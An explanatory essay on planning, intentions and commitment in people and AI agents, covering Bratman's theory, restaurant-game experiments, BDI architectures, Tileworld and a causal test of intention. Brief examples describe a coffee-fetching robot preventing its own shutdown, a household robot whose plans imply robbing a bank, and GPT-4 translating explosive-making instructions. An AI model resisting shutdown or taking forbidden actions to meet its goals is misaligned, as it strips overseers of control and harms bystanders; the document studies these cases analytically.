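Her team has begun to build systems along these lines. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, the system passes hard choices to a hiring committee, whose answers affect how the system handles later candidates. The team is also developing an app that explains the values at stake in a personal choice and asks the user for possible commitments.

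Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which AI systems she means. If Ana asks an advanced language model about midwifery and mental health nursing, it can explain why the choice between them is hard. Wang still doubts that such models identify hard choices in the strict sense. But even if they don't, a single reward score doesn't prevent them from giving the right advice. In RLHF, the score ranks answers, not careers, and the highest-scoring answer may decline to rank the careers. Chang's criticism is stronger against systems that add up weighted criteria and act on the total. Wang argues that these systems can't represent a hard choice at all.

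Wang also sketches a remedy for those systems, which is to use several reward models with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when the models disagree. In the case of the frightened patient, staying would score higher than leaving, by 4 to 3, in a model that gave patients a weight of 2, but lower, by 2.8 to 3, in one that gave them a weight of 1.4. The models would still disagree if the agency's pay rose slightly, from 3 to 3.1, just as £200 didn't settle Ana's choice of career. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weights to include.

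### Where the account of valuing falls short

People value things they have never formed a personal policy about. Ana may love the river she grew up beside without having settled how much weight to give it. Bratman's claim is only about central cases, and a defender could add that people can acquire personal policies gradually, without making a decision. If Ana voted for a new road and then realised that she had forgotten about the river, she might regard this as a mistake in her reasoning, which would suggest that she already had such a policy. But she may also value her late grandmother's courage, which she hardly needs to weigh in a decision.

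People also have personal policies about things they don't value. Ana always takes parking charges into account, but only because she is short of money. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) exclude such cases by defining a value, much as Bratman does, as a set of criteria that someone pays attention to when choosing and regards as part of living well. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend, checking that it is open is just practical, but wanting a place that allows intimate conversation may reflect a value.

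They used a chatbot to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what they would attend to in answering three divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. This suggests that people recognise values in this form, but it doesn't show that they attend to the same things when they make real decisions.

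A more serious problem is that someone can be alienated from one of her personal policies. Suppose Ana's father taught her to put money first, and she does so consistently but wishes she didn't. Bratman requires that a person be satisfied with such a policy, meaning roughly that it doesn't conflict with her other policies about what to give weight to. This handles Ana's case if she also has a personal policy of putting patients first. It doesn't help if her father shaped all her policies and they fit together, but she feels that none of them is hers.

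Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing also involves emotion. Someone who values a friendship treats the friend's needs as reasons, but is also liable to be hurt by a betrayal and to feel that the hurt is warranted. A personal policy about deliberation covers only the treatment of needs as reasons. Gibbard extends planning to feelings, though he admits that this sounds artificial, because people can't choose what to feel. If he resents someone for taking the last piece of cake and then concludes that the other person had every right to it, his resentment may subside, much as if he had planned not to feel it.

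Feelings don't always follow such judgements, though. Ana might give her patients' needs all the weight they deserve and believe that grief is warranted when one of them dies, yet feel nothing. Bratman could say that she still values her patients, since she does everything for them that valuing requires. Scheffler would say that something is missing, and the planning theory has no obvious way to supply it.

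## Do people keep to plans in ways a reward maximiser would not?

If Ana studies on ten Thursdays in a row, she may be keeping to her plan, or studying may just be what she most wants to do on each of those evenings. Her behaviour would be the same either way, so an experimenter can tell the two apart only when the option someone settled on is no longer the best one.

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) created such a case with a computer game. Players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The restaurants were equally good and equally far from the start, and players had to reach one in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment.

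Players knew that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square on each step. In the first nine rounds, these drifts were random. In the tenth, when the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure the opposite way. Suppose a player is seven steps from each restaurant and moves left, expecting to be six steps from the left restaurant and eight from the right one. The drift instead leaves her eight steps from the left restaurant and six from the right one, so she would save two steps by going right.

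Of 50 students, 35 went to the restaurant they had first headed for. Cheng and colleagues ran an MDP agent 50 times on the same task, with a reward for reaching either restaurant and some random error in its choices. The agent never went to the restaurant it had first headed for. No student reported noticing anything unusual about the last round. A few of the random drifts in earlier rounds had similar effects by chance. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, players kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the agent did in 26 of 52.

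### Closing off a choice and planning a step ahead

In a second experiment, barriers on the map formed a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant and the other left both within reach, but the two were equally long, so the MDP agent had no preference between them. The 20 students chose the path to only one restaurant 65% of the time if they had taken two steps before reaching the crossroads, 86% after four steps and 80% after six. After one step or none, they showed no clear preference.

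Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They repeated the experiment online with 61 people. When the crossroads came after four steps, people chose the closed path 64% of the time. When it came at the start, they chose it only 34% of the time, which suggests that people who hadn't yet decided preferred to keep their options open. In a version with the same barriers but with both restaurants reachable by either path, people had no preference between the paths, so the layout of the barriers can't explain the result. The planning theory doesn't strictly predict self-binding, since Bratman treats it as something people do in special cases, but it is hard to see why anyone would do it unless they had already settled on a restaurant.

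The third experiment was a game like Pac-Man, with two dots always on the screen. When the player ate one, a new dot appeared somewhere else. A player who planned ahead might have settled on the old dot before the new one appeared. Twenty students played 315 rounds each. When the two dots were equally far away, they chose the old one about 60% of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new dot. They still chose the old dot in 17% of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% of rounds when it was five steps further away than the old one.

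### Alone and in company

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated their restaurant game with four groups of 50 people. Among people playing alone in a private room, 56% kept to their original restaurant after the engineered drift, compared with 70% in the first study. Carelessness is not a good explanation for this persistence, because players ended up at the wrong restaurant only 1.8% of the time in the nine earlier rounds.

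| Situation | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone | 56% |
| Alongside a computer agent they believed was a person | 88% |
| Alongside another person | 92% |
| With someone reading a book in the same room | 86% |

The person reading the book was not playing or watching the screen. In the two conditions with a second player, participants knew that the other player's choice did not affect their own result.

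Players also committed later when playing alongside a second player. They took longer to show which restaurant they were heading for, perhaps because they were waiting to see where the other was going. The person with the book had no such effect. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had reported that an observer made people commit sooner, but the fuller study did not find this.

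These results fit Bratman's argument that plans help people coordinate, because someone who changes direction is harder for others to predict. They fit less well with his other argument, that plans save effort. Working out a new route takes no more thought when someone is reading nearby, yet persistence rose by 30 percentage points. The results also raise a problem for learning about people by watching them, since people may stick to their plans more firmly when they have company.

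### Could a reward maximiser do the same?

The agent that never persisted had a reward for both restaurants and no record of which one it had been heading for. An agent that does persist is easy to build. An MDP agent with a reward only for the left restaurant would go back to the left after the drift. So would an agent with rewards for both, if it were penalised more for changing its target than for taking two extra steps.

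A reward with a penalty for switching can describe the results of the dot game. Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve in which the log-odds of choosing the old dot were 0.47 when the dots were equally far away, and rose by 0.56 for each step by which the old dot was closer. With two options, this kind of curve is the same as the Boltzmann formula. Dividing 0.47 by 0.56 gives 0.84, so players treated the old dot as if it were 0.84 of a step closer than it was. An agent that valued each step saved at 1, lost 0.84 for abandoning its next target and chose with β = 0.56 would produce the same curve.

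Cheng and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that an agent that picked one restaurant at random and pursued it until it arrived would partly reproduce the persistence. It wouldn't reproduce the self-binding, because the open path is just as good a way of reaching the restaurant it has picked. A switching cost doesn't explain the self-binding either, since an agent can avoid the cost by not switching. A modeller could add a cost for keeping two destinations in mind, but then people should also have chosen the closed path when the crossroads came at the start, and they did the opposite.

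The group's own model of commitment, described in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), is itself an MDP agent with some additions. The agent begins with a reward that averages the two restaurants. As it moves, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate which restaurant an imaginary observer would think it was heading for. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 8 percentage points, for example 55% and 45%, it picks one restaurant, usually the likelier one, and drops the reward for the other. It then also earns a reward for entering squares that make its destination obvious. The researchers set the threshold and the size of this extra reward to fit people's choices at the crossroads. With the same settings, the agent kept to its original restaurant in 90% of the rounds with an engineered drift, compared with 95% for people on the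 same kind of map. A version without the additions did so in 55%, about the rate expected by chance.

A reward maximiser can therefore behave as these players did, but every agent that does so has a record of the restaurant it has settled on, which the first agent lacked. The agent can't work this out from the map, because the restaurants are identical and a player's square after the drift doesn't show where she was heading before it. The record also has to last through small changes in circumstances and stop the agent from reconsidering the other restaurant at every step. Those are two of the jobs that Bratman gives to intentions. Anyone who makes this objection therefore accepts the psychological claim that people are guided by what they have settled on as well as by what they want. Whether this is best represented as part of a reward function remains open.

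The result also matters for anyone who uses the simpler agent to infer people's desires, as many psychologists do. If an observer assumed that a player had no commitments and saw her walk two extra steps to the left restaurant, he would conclude that she liked it better than the right one. But she had no preference until she happened to set off to the left.

### Sunk costs

When a choice has turned out badly and people persist with it because of what they have already spent and can't get back, economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. Ana commits this fallacy, rather than keeping to a plan, if she dislikes nursing but takes the exam because she has already paid the fee.

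One finding from the restaurant game seems to support this interpretation. For each extra step that players took before showing where they were heading, the odds that they would persist rose by 22%. Cheng and colleagues think these players were more firmly committed because they had deliberated for longer, but the players had also walked further. However, those early steps brought them closer to both restaurants equally, so the effort had not gone towards one in particular. And in the dot game, players favoured the old dot before they had taken a step towards it.

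Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tried to remove sunk costs. They showed adults pairs of characters in trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones, and asked which they wanted to help. They then revealed that helping the chosen family would take 20 mouse clicks and helping the other would take five. Participants had done no work yet and could switch, but over four rounds they kept to the harder task 72% of the time on average. Another group, who saw the number of clicks before choosing, took the harder task 28.5% of the time.

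Some of this difference may come from preference. In the second group, the harder task went with a participant's favourite family only about half the time. If people took it only when they liked a family enough to do the extra clicking, a rate of 28.5% would mean that they liked their favourite that much in about 57% of rounds. In the first group, the harder task always went with the family they had chosen, so they would have kept to it in about 57% of rounds even if choosing had no effect. The other 15 points would be the effect of choosing, which is more modest than the full difference, and there were only 56 participants.

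In half the rounds of a second experiment, Chu and Schulz told participants that the family they had chosen no longer needed help. Participants then kept to the harder task in an average of 0.85 out of two rounds, down from 1.41. The planning theory would predict this, since people should drop an intention that no longer serves a purpose, as Ana would if the college cancelled her exam. But someone acting only on her preferences would also lose interest in helping kittens that were already safe.

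Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as a person adopts it, because it helps her decide what to do and think about next. If so, a reward function could include this value too, but it would have to assign that value to whichever goal the person had adopted.

### When children begin to commit

Chu and Schulz also tested 42 children aged four to six, who helped the characters by copying easy or difficult drawings. Data collection was still under way, but the children's results were very close to the adults'. The children kept to the harder drawing in 70% of rounds when they had chosen first, and chose it in 28.5% when they saw both drawings beforehand.

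Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, found a sharper change with age. They gave the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou. Across all distances, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 56.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for adults. The five-year-olds chose it 44.2% of the time, so if anything they preferred the new one.

The two studies are compatible if it is harder to keep to a choice that nobody has asked for. The children in Chu and Schulz's study had just told an adult whom they wanted to help, and the adult reminded them of it. In the dot game, children had to choose the next target without prompting and then ignore a new dot that appeared. Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the children used a cue to prepare for what came next. Children who used the cue more tended to choose the old dot more often, with a correlation of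 0.40, or 0.32 after allowing for age. The researchers suggest that commitment depends on this kind of attention, though we can't tell from a correlation which comes first.

This is some evidence that keeping to a plan is an ability people have to develop, not just a result of being slow to react. If it were only slowness, we might expect younger children to keep to their plans more.

### From games to ordinary life

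People lost very little by keeping to their plans in these experiments. A player who went back to her original restaurant lost two steps, and in the laboratory studies everyone received the same bonus afterwards. In the dot game, the old dot's advantage was worth less than one step, and players usually abandoned it when the other was much closer. We can't tell from these results whether Ana will keep studying for three months when her friends are going to concerts. But the simplicity of the games makes it more striking that people persisted even when finding a new route took almost no thought.

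Psychologists have studied whether people do more of what they intend if they plan it in detail. An implementation intention, a term associated with the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Ana's might be "if it is seven o'clock on Thursday, I will sit down with the anatomy book". Cheng and colleagues describe a study in which Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked people in early December to list projects they wanted to finish over the Christmas holiday, then followed up four weeks after the holiday. Those who made more detailed plans were more likely to have finished.

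This supports Bratman's claim that people have to fill in their plans, since some people wanted and intended to finish a project but didn't. It is weaker evidence that intentions differ from desires. A specific time and place may work mainly as a reminder, which would also help someone who acted only on her desires. Such studies also often rely on questionnaires, so they measure what people say they achieved.

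Many people also make plans they never carry out, such as New Year's resolutions. Cheng and colleagues say someone might drop an intention because her will weakens or because she learns something that makes a new plan sensible. The planning theory allows for both, which makes it harder to test. If Ana goes to the concert, a defender can call it a lapse, and if she stays at home, the defender can say she kept to her plan. The restaurant game avoids this problem by comparing the rate at which people persist with the rate expected if they had no commitment. A study of Ana would need a similar comparison, such as how often she goes out on evenings when she wants to go just as much but hasn't planned to study.

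Because of the gap, an assistant that knows what someone intends still can't predict with much confidence what she will do. It would have to estimate how often she follows through, which probably varies between a plan to buy milk and a plan to change careers.

### What other people expect

People seem to expect one another to keep to their intentions. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants predicted the actions of someone with conflicting desires and expected her plans to be consistent with her intentions. This was a conference poster, so it carries less weight than the full studies.

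In the two-player restaurant game, participants who played alongside the computer agent went to a different restaurant from it in 70% of rounds, although they knew they could share. When the agent showed its destination first, they went elsewhere 71% of the time. When they showed theirs first, the figure was 55%, no different from chance, though this happened in only 29 rounds. Cheng and colleagues think that participants treated a restaurant as claimed once another player had visibly set off for it. If so, they were assuming that the other player would keep going.

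Everyday language also distinguishes wanting from intending. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, propose that people tell the two apart by what the state of mind is about, what role it plays in reasoning, and how much commitment it involves. For the first criterion, they examined almost 400 uses of verbs in American newspapers and magazines. What followed "intend", "plan" and "decide" was about the person herself in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". For example, Ana can want her sister to pass an exam, but she can only intend an action of her own, such as helping her sister study.

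To study the role of intention in reasoning, Malle and Knobe asked 206 students to fill in the missing verb in sentences. In one, Beth badly needed money, "so she ___ to buy high-risk stock", and 89% chose "plan", "intend" or "decide". In another, Beth "___ to buy high-risk stock" but was worried about heavy losses, and 30% chose one of those verbs. The action was the same, but the first sentence presented it as the conclusion of her reasoning and the second as something she was still considering.

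This is close to Bratman's idea of settling a question, but that is only half of his theory. The students associated intentions with the end of deliberation, while Bratman is at least as interested in how an intention then becomes the starting point for more reasoning about means. Malle and Knobe acknowledge that intentions can work this way, and they are describing how people use the concept, not what intentions are.

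People's choice of words is also only a rough guide to whether they have made up their minds. In one example, 43% of students chose a verb of intention to fill the blank in a statement that Carl "___ to make a large charity donation", even though he knew little about charities. Some of them may have thought that Carl had already decided to give and only had to choose a charity, which would make his plan a partial one.

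## How have intentions been made precise enough for a computer?

When Ana tells a colleague that she intends to study on Thursdays, the colleague knows roughly what to expect. A programmer who wants a machine to have intentions must spell out much more, such as which new options the machine should ignore and when it may give up an intention. Bratman and several computer scientists began to write down such rules in the late 1980s.

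### IRMA, an architecture built around plans

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, begin by noting that AI planning programs searched for actions that would achieve a given goal, while decision theorists explained how to choose among options that someone had already listed. A robot has to do both while the world keeps changing, so the longer it deliberates, the more likely the facts it started from are out of date.

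Their design became known as IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, desires and adopted plans, plus a plan library of recipes the agent could use, such as ways to get a book. Researchers call such designs BDI architectures, for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states.

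Suppose Ana's mind worked like IRMA, and a friend offered her a ticket for Thursday's concert.

1. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in her plans. She intends to study anatomy but has no up-to-date book, so it proposes borrowing one or buying one.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options that arise from changes in the world. The concert enters here, because it isn't a means to anything Ana already intends.
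3. The compatibility filter compares each option with her plans. Both ways of getting a book pass. The concert clashes with her studying, so it fails.
4. The filter override runs alongside the compatibility filter and checks for conditions that justify a second look, such as a friend's last night in town. If the concert meets none of them, Ana never weighs up how much she would enjoy it. If it meets one, her intention to study that evening is open to reconsideration.
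5. Deliberation weighs the remaining options by her beliefs and desires. She decides to borrow the book. If the concert has triggered the override, she also compares it with studying, and may still decide to study.
6. Her decisions become intentions and join her plans, where they may leave new gaps for the means-end reasoner to fill.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less work than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest one that checks whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. They accept that fast filters make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that are compatible with them. For example, if Ana's filter reserved all of Thursday evening for study, it would block a concert that started after she had finished.

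### Caution and boldness

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan leads it to reconsider, and bold when it carries on with the plan. Either response can be a mistake. Suppose that the time and concentration Ana would lose by thinking properly about the concert are worth 1.

| The concert, compared with studying | If she reconsiders | If she doesn't |
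|---|---|---|
| Better by 3 | She gains 2 overall | She misses a gain of 2 |
| Better by 0.5 | She loses 0.5 overall | She avoids a loss of 0.5 |
| Worse | She loses 1 and studies anyway | She avoids a loss of 1 |

In the middle row, Ana does well to study even though the concert is the better option. Bratman and colleagues give a similar example with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and takes a new tube along. If the only problem is that someone turned the contrast down, reconsidering saves a tube. If Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take so long that Rosie should simply have replaced it, even if repair is slightly better.

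No override can avoid all of these mistakes. If an override could pick out only the cases where deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and switch at once. A designer can only trade one kind of error against the other. When tubes are expensive, it may be best for Rosie to reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, though this will sometimes waste time. Bratman and colleagues don't specify what conditions the override should contain.

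### Commitment as a persistent goal

IRMA is a block diagram, and it leaves open what exactly it means for an agent to be committed to something. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), give a definition in formal logic. They begin with a persistent goal. Ana has a persistent goal of being a qualified nurse if three conditions hold:

- She has chosen that she will be a qualified nurse later.
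- She believes that she is not one now.
- She will not stop choosing it until she believes either that she is a qualified nurse or that she never will be.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write the definition in symbols. With single letters in place of their operators, it comes to this:

P(φ) ≡ C(Lφ) ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ ([B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ)] ≺ ¬C(Lφ))

Here φ is what the agent wants to bring about, and P(φ) means she has it as a persistent goal. C stands for what she has chosen, B for what she believes, L for "later", ¬ for "not" and □ for "always". The last part has the form p ≺ q, which means if q ever comes true, p comes true first.

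To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Ana removes herself from the rota by clicking the wrong button, she hasn't carried out an intention to give up her shift. Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment to depend on other beliefs and goals. For example, Ana's commitment to studying could depend on her plan to take the exam, so she could give up studying if she decided not to take it.

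The definition has to deal with side effects. Cohen and Levesque model belief and choice with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might turn out. Ana believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit her beliefs. She chooses whatever is true in all the worlds she has selected from among these. If she chooses to take Thursdays off and is sure this will leave the ward short-staffed, it is short-staffed in every world she has selected, so she has chosen the shortage too. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "package deal" problem in their lecture notes and give the example of someone who intends to go to the dentist and expects it to hurt.

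Cohen and Levesque answer that Ana isn't committed to the shortage. If she hears that her manager may find a replacement, she will stop choosing the shortage even though she thinks it could still happen, so it fails the third condition. This answer resembles Bratman's point about the two bombers, but it works only if Ana's beliefs change. If she remains certain that Thursdays off mean a shortage, and then gets her Thursdays off, the shortage meets all three conditions. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that part of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision.

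Munindar Singh makes the best-known criticism in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*. He argues that a rigorous theory of commitment has to relate commitment to the rationality of agents with limited resources, and that Cohen and Levesque's theory falls short. The three conditions don't allow Ana to give up a goal because pursuing it now takes too many resources.

Singh also found that the logic has some absurd consequences, which Creel and colleagues set out. One follows from the assumption that nobody pursues a goal forever. Suppose Ana has a persistent goal that the city will run an earlier bus to the exam hall. She must eventually drop the goal, but she can do so only once she believes that the bus is running or that it never will. If she never rules the bus out, she must come to believe that it is running. If her beliefs about the bus are also always correct, then it is running.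 The logic therefore implies that the city will run the bus even if Ana does nothing to bring it about.

Another problem is that, under the theory, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. If Ana has just pressed an alarm on the ward, she can't have a persistent goal of having just pressed it, because she believes she already has. The theory also requires her to know every step in advance, so she couldn't pursue two plans at once without first working out how their steps would alternate.

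Creel and colleagues fix all three problems. They add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever. They also require an intended action to have an expected result, so Ana can press the alarm a second time to alert whoever is in earshot now. Finally, they distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment without a complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes she is about to carry out a plan that will succeed. Weak intentions bring the logic closer to Bratman's partial plans.

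### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire. It represents the future as a tree, with a branch for each thing the agent could do next and separate branches for success and failure. Ana can therefore act on her intention to pass the exam and still fail.

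They then describe three strategies for keeping commitments. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives it up if it believes success is impossible, as in Cohen and Levesque's definition. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the goal.

| What Ana comes to think | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
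|---|---|---|---|
| She has qualified as a nurse | Drops the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| She can never qualify | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| She would rather be a musician | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

Open-minded commitment seems the most human of the three, but it depends on what counts as losing a goal. If every strong wish to be somewhere else counted, Ana would hardly be committed at all. All three strategies concern when she may drop an intention, so they don't cover her going to the concert while still intending to take the exam.

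### Databases of dated commitments

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes when an agent should reconsider a decision from how it should revise the rest of its plans if it changes its mind. If Ana decides to take a different exam in September, she has to cancel her June registration and may want her Thursday shift back for the summer.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating the revision of intentions as a database management problem. A planning program decides what to do, and a database keeps the resulting commitments consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit worked out early rules for revising beliefs and intentions together. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) develops these rules into a full logic.

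A household robot called Bobby illustrates the problem. The first version drops each task as soon as someone gives it another, so nothing gets done. The second leaves everything until the last moment and reaches the grocery shop just after it closes. The third can keep a schedule but can't rearrange it. It agrees to start a three-hour cleaning of the house at noon, so it fails to buy the dinner ingredients at two.

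In their system, an intention is a pair (a, t), an action and the time for doing it. Suppose Ana can afford the exam fee now or a festival ticket next week, but not both:

◇₀do(fee)₀ ∧ ◇₀do(festival)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(do(fee)₀ ∧ do(festival)₁)

The symbol ◇₀ means "it is possible, as of time 0", and do(fee)₀ means that she pays the fee at time 0. Because each purchase is possible but the combination isn't, the system needs a precondition for each sequence of actions as well as for each single action.

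van Zee and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs don't depend on what the agent intends. Weak beliefs do, such as Ana's belief that she will be registered because she is going to pay the fee. She can build on weak beliefs, for example by planning her journey to the exam hall. The database is coherent if she weakly believes that she could carry out all her intentions together.

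If new information makes this impossible, Ana has to drop some intentions. She may also have to drop older intentions when she adopts a new one, but she can't change her beliefs to accommodate it. Suppose she decides to buy the festival ticket. She then has to drop her intention to pay the fee, along with the belief that she will be registered, which depended on that intention, and everything she had based on that belief. The database doesn't evaluate whether the festival was a good idea, because the planning program has already made that decision.

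Coherence in this sense is weaker than the means-end coherence Bratman requires. It only rules out intending an action while believing that its preconditions won't hold. Ana's intentions could be coherent even if she reached the registration deadline intending to take the exam but without having decided to register, as long as she didn't believe she would be unregistered.

A check on what is possible can also let in unwelcome plans, because it doesn't cover what Bobby's owners would accept. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later but has too little money for both. The two intentions may still be coherent if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If robbery is the only way to carry out both, the database implies that Bobby will do it.

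### Tileworld and the pace of change

A simulation makes it easier to test when an agent should reconsider its intentions. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes to earn points. Obstacles block its way, and new holes appear while it works. The grid is a simplified version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

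Cariani explains how their agent chooses a hole. In one version, it calculates a likely value:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 · dist(h, tᵢ))

The score is the number of points for filling hole h, dist(a, h) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles needed to fill it. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points that is four steps away. Filling it takes two tiles, which are one and two steps from the hole, so its likely value is 5 / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. Then a hole worth 8 points appears ten steps away, with tiles two and three steps from it. Its likely value is 8 / (10 + 4 + 6) = 0.4, so the agent should keep heading for the first hole.

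The filter override compares only the scores. It triggers deliberation if the new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin v. With v = 2, the 3-point difference is enough, so the agent calculates both likely values and keeps its original plan. With v = 4, it ignores the new hole and skips the calculation, though this saves little because the calculation is so short. Pollack and Ringuette point out that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple.

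In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments on a variant of Tileworld in which agents reconsidered at fixed intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a bold one only after finishing its current task, and others fell in between. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. So no single degree of stability is right everywhere, which fits Bratman's view that habits of reconsideration should be judged by how well they work in the long run. We can't tell from these experiments how quickly the world changes for someone like Ana, whose syllabus may stay the same for a year while her shifts change every week.

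### Cariani's cheap trigger

Cariani objects that reconsidering at set times ignores what has changed. Comparing scores is better, but it is too specific to Tileworld and can fail even there. Suppose an agent needs only 2 more points to reach its target and is heading for a distant hole worth 5. It should consider a hole worth 2 right beside it, but an override triggered by higher scores won't prompt it to do so.

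Generalising the override to trigger reconsideration whenever a new option seems sufficiently more desirable overall would save little computation, because working out how desirable each option is overall is what deliberation is for.

Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues treated whether to deliberate as a decision in its own right. In one of their models, the agent divides its average distance from locations on the grid by the number of new holes since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is greater than its distance from the hole it is heading for. With an average distance of 6 and two new holes, the result is 3, so the agent would carry on towards a hole two steps away but reconsider if the hole were five steps away. Cariani replies that this is just a rough test of the surroundings, and that it is incomplete because it ignores how much the holes are worth.

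Cariani's own proposal is to reconsider when an option is much better in one respect that the agent can check at almost no cost:

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Each dᵢ measures one factor that affects how desirable an option is, and each factor has its own threshold τᵢ. In Tileworld, the factors might be points and distance. For Ana, one might be enjoyment. If she rates the concert 8 for enjoyment and studying 2, the difference of 6 exceeds a threshold of 5, so she would reconsider. She would not reconsider for a pub quiz rated 5, because the difference is only 3. When she deliberates, she also takes the exam into account and may stay in.

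An agent compares an option only with the settled answer to the same question. Ana compares the concert with studying because both answer the question of what to do on Thursday evening. If she had no plans for that evening, the override would not apply, and she would decide in the ordinary way.

One weakness is that an option could be slightly better in every respect and still never trigger the override. Cariani allows a designer to add more factors, such as progress towards a target score, which could include combinations of existing factors. But each addition makes the check more like full deliberation. Cariani also says the proposal still needs testing against its rivals in simulations.

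### A causal test for what an agent intends

Engineers don't program today's language models with a store of intentions, so an observer can't look one up. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that BDI systems usually take intention as given and don't combine easily with statistical learning. They offer a test based on cause and effect. An agent that chose action a intended to cause outcome o if some other action a′ would have been just as good, had o been guaranteed to follow from that too:

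EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed)

Suppose that Ana gives up her shift, gaining an evening of study with an expected utility of 4 and losing pay worth 2. Her total is 2, compared with 0 for working the shift. If she could work and still have the evening of study, working would be worth 4, which is more than she gets by giving up the shift, so she intended to get the evening. If the ward would be short-staffed even when she worked, working would still be worth 0 and she would still give up the shift, so she didn't intend the shortage. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car had been going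 to be destroyed anyway.

People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax bill, and would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore let an observer guarantee several outcomes at once, but only the smallest set that would make keeping the money as good as giving it. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but this is not in the smallest set, so it does not count as intended. The definition covers means as well as ends, so if a robot can fetch coffee only by preventing people from switching it off, it intends to prevent them.

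In a second version of the test, which doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities, the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and departs from its usual behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. They apply the second version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one agent, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

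They also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, the model had intended to get the user medical help.

A third example shows that the test can be fragile, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome can easily change something else too. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed, the test implies that it intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made avoiding harm seem more important.

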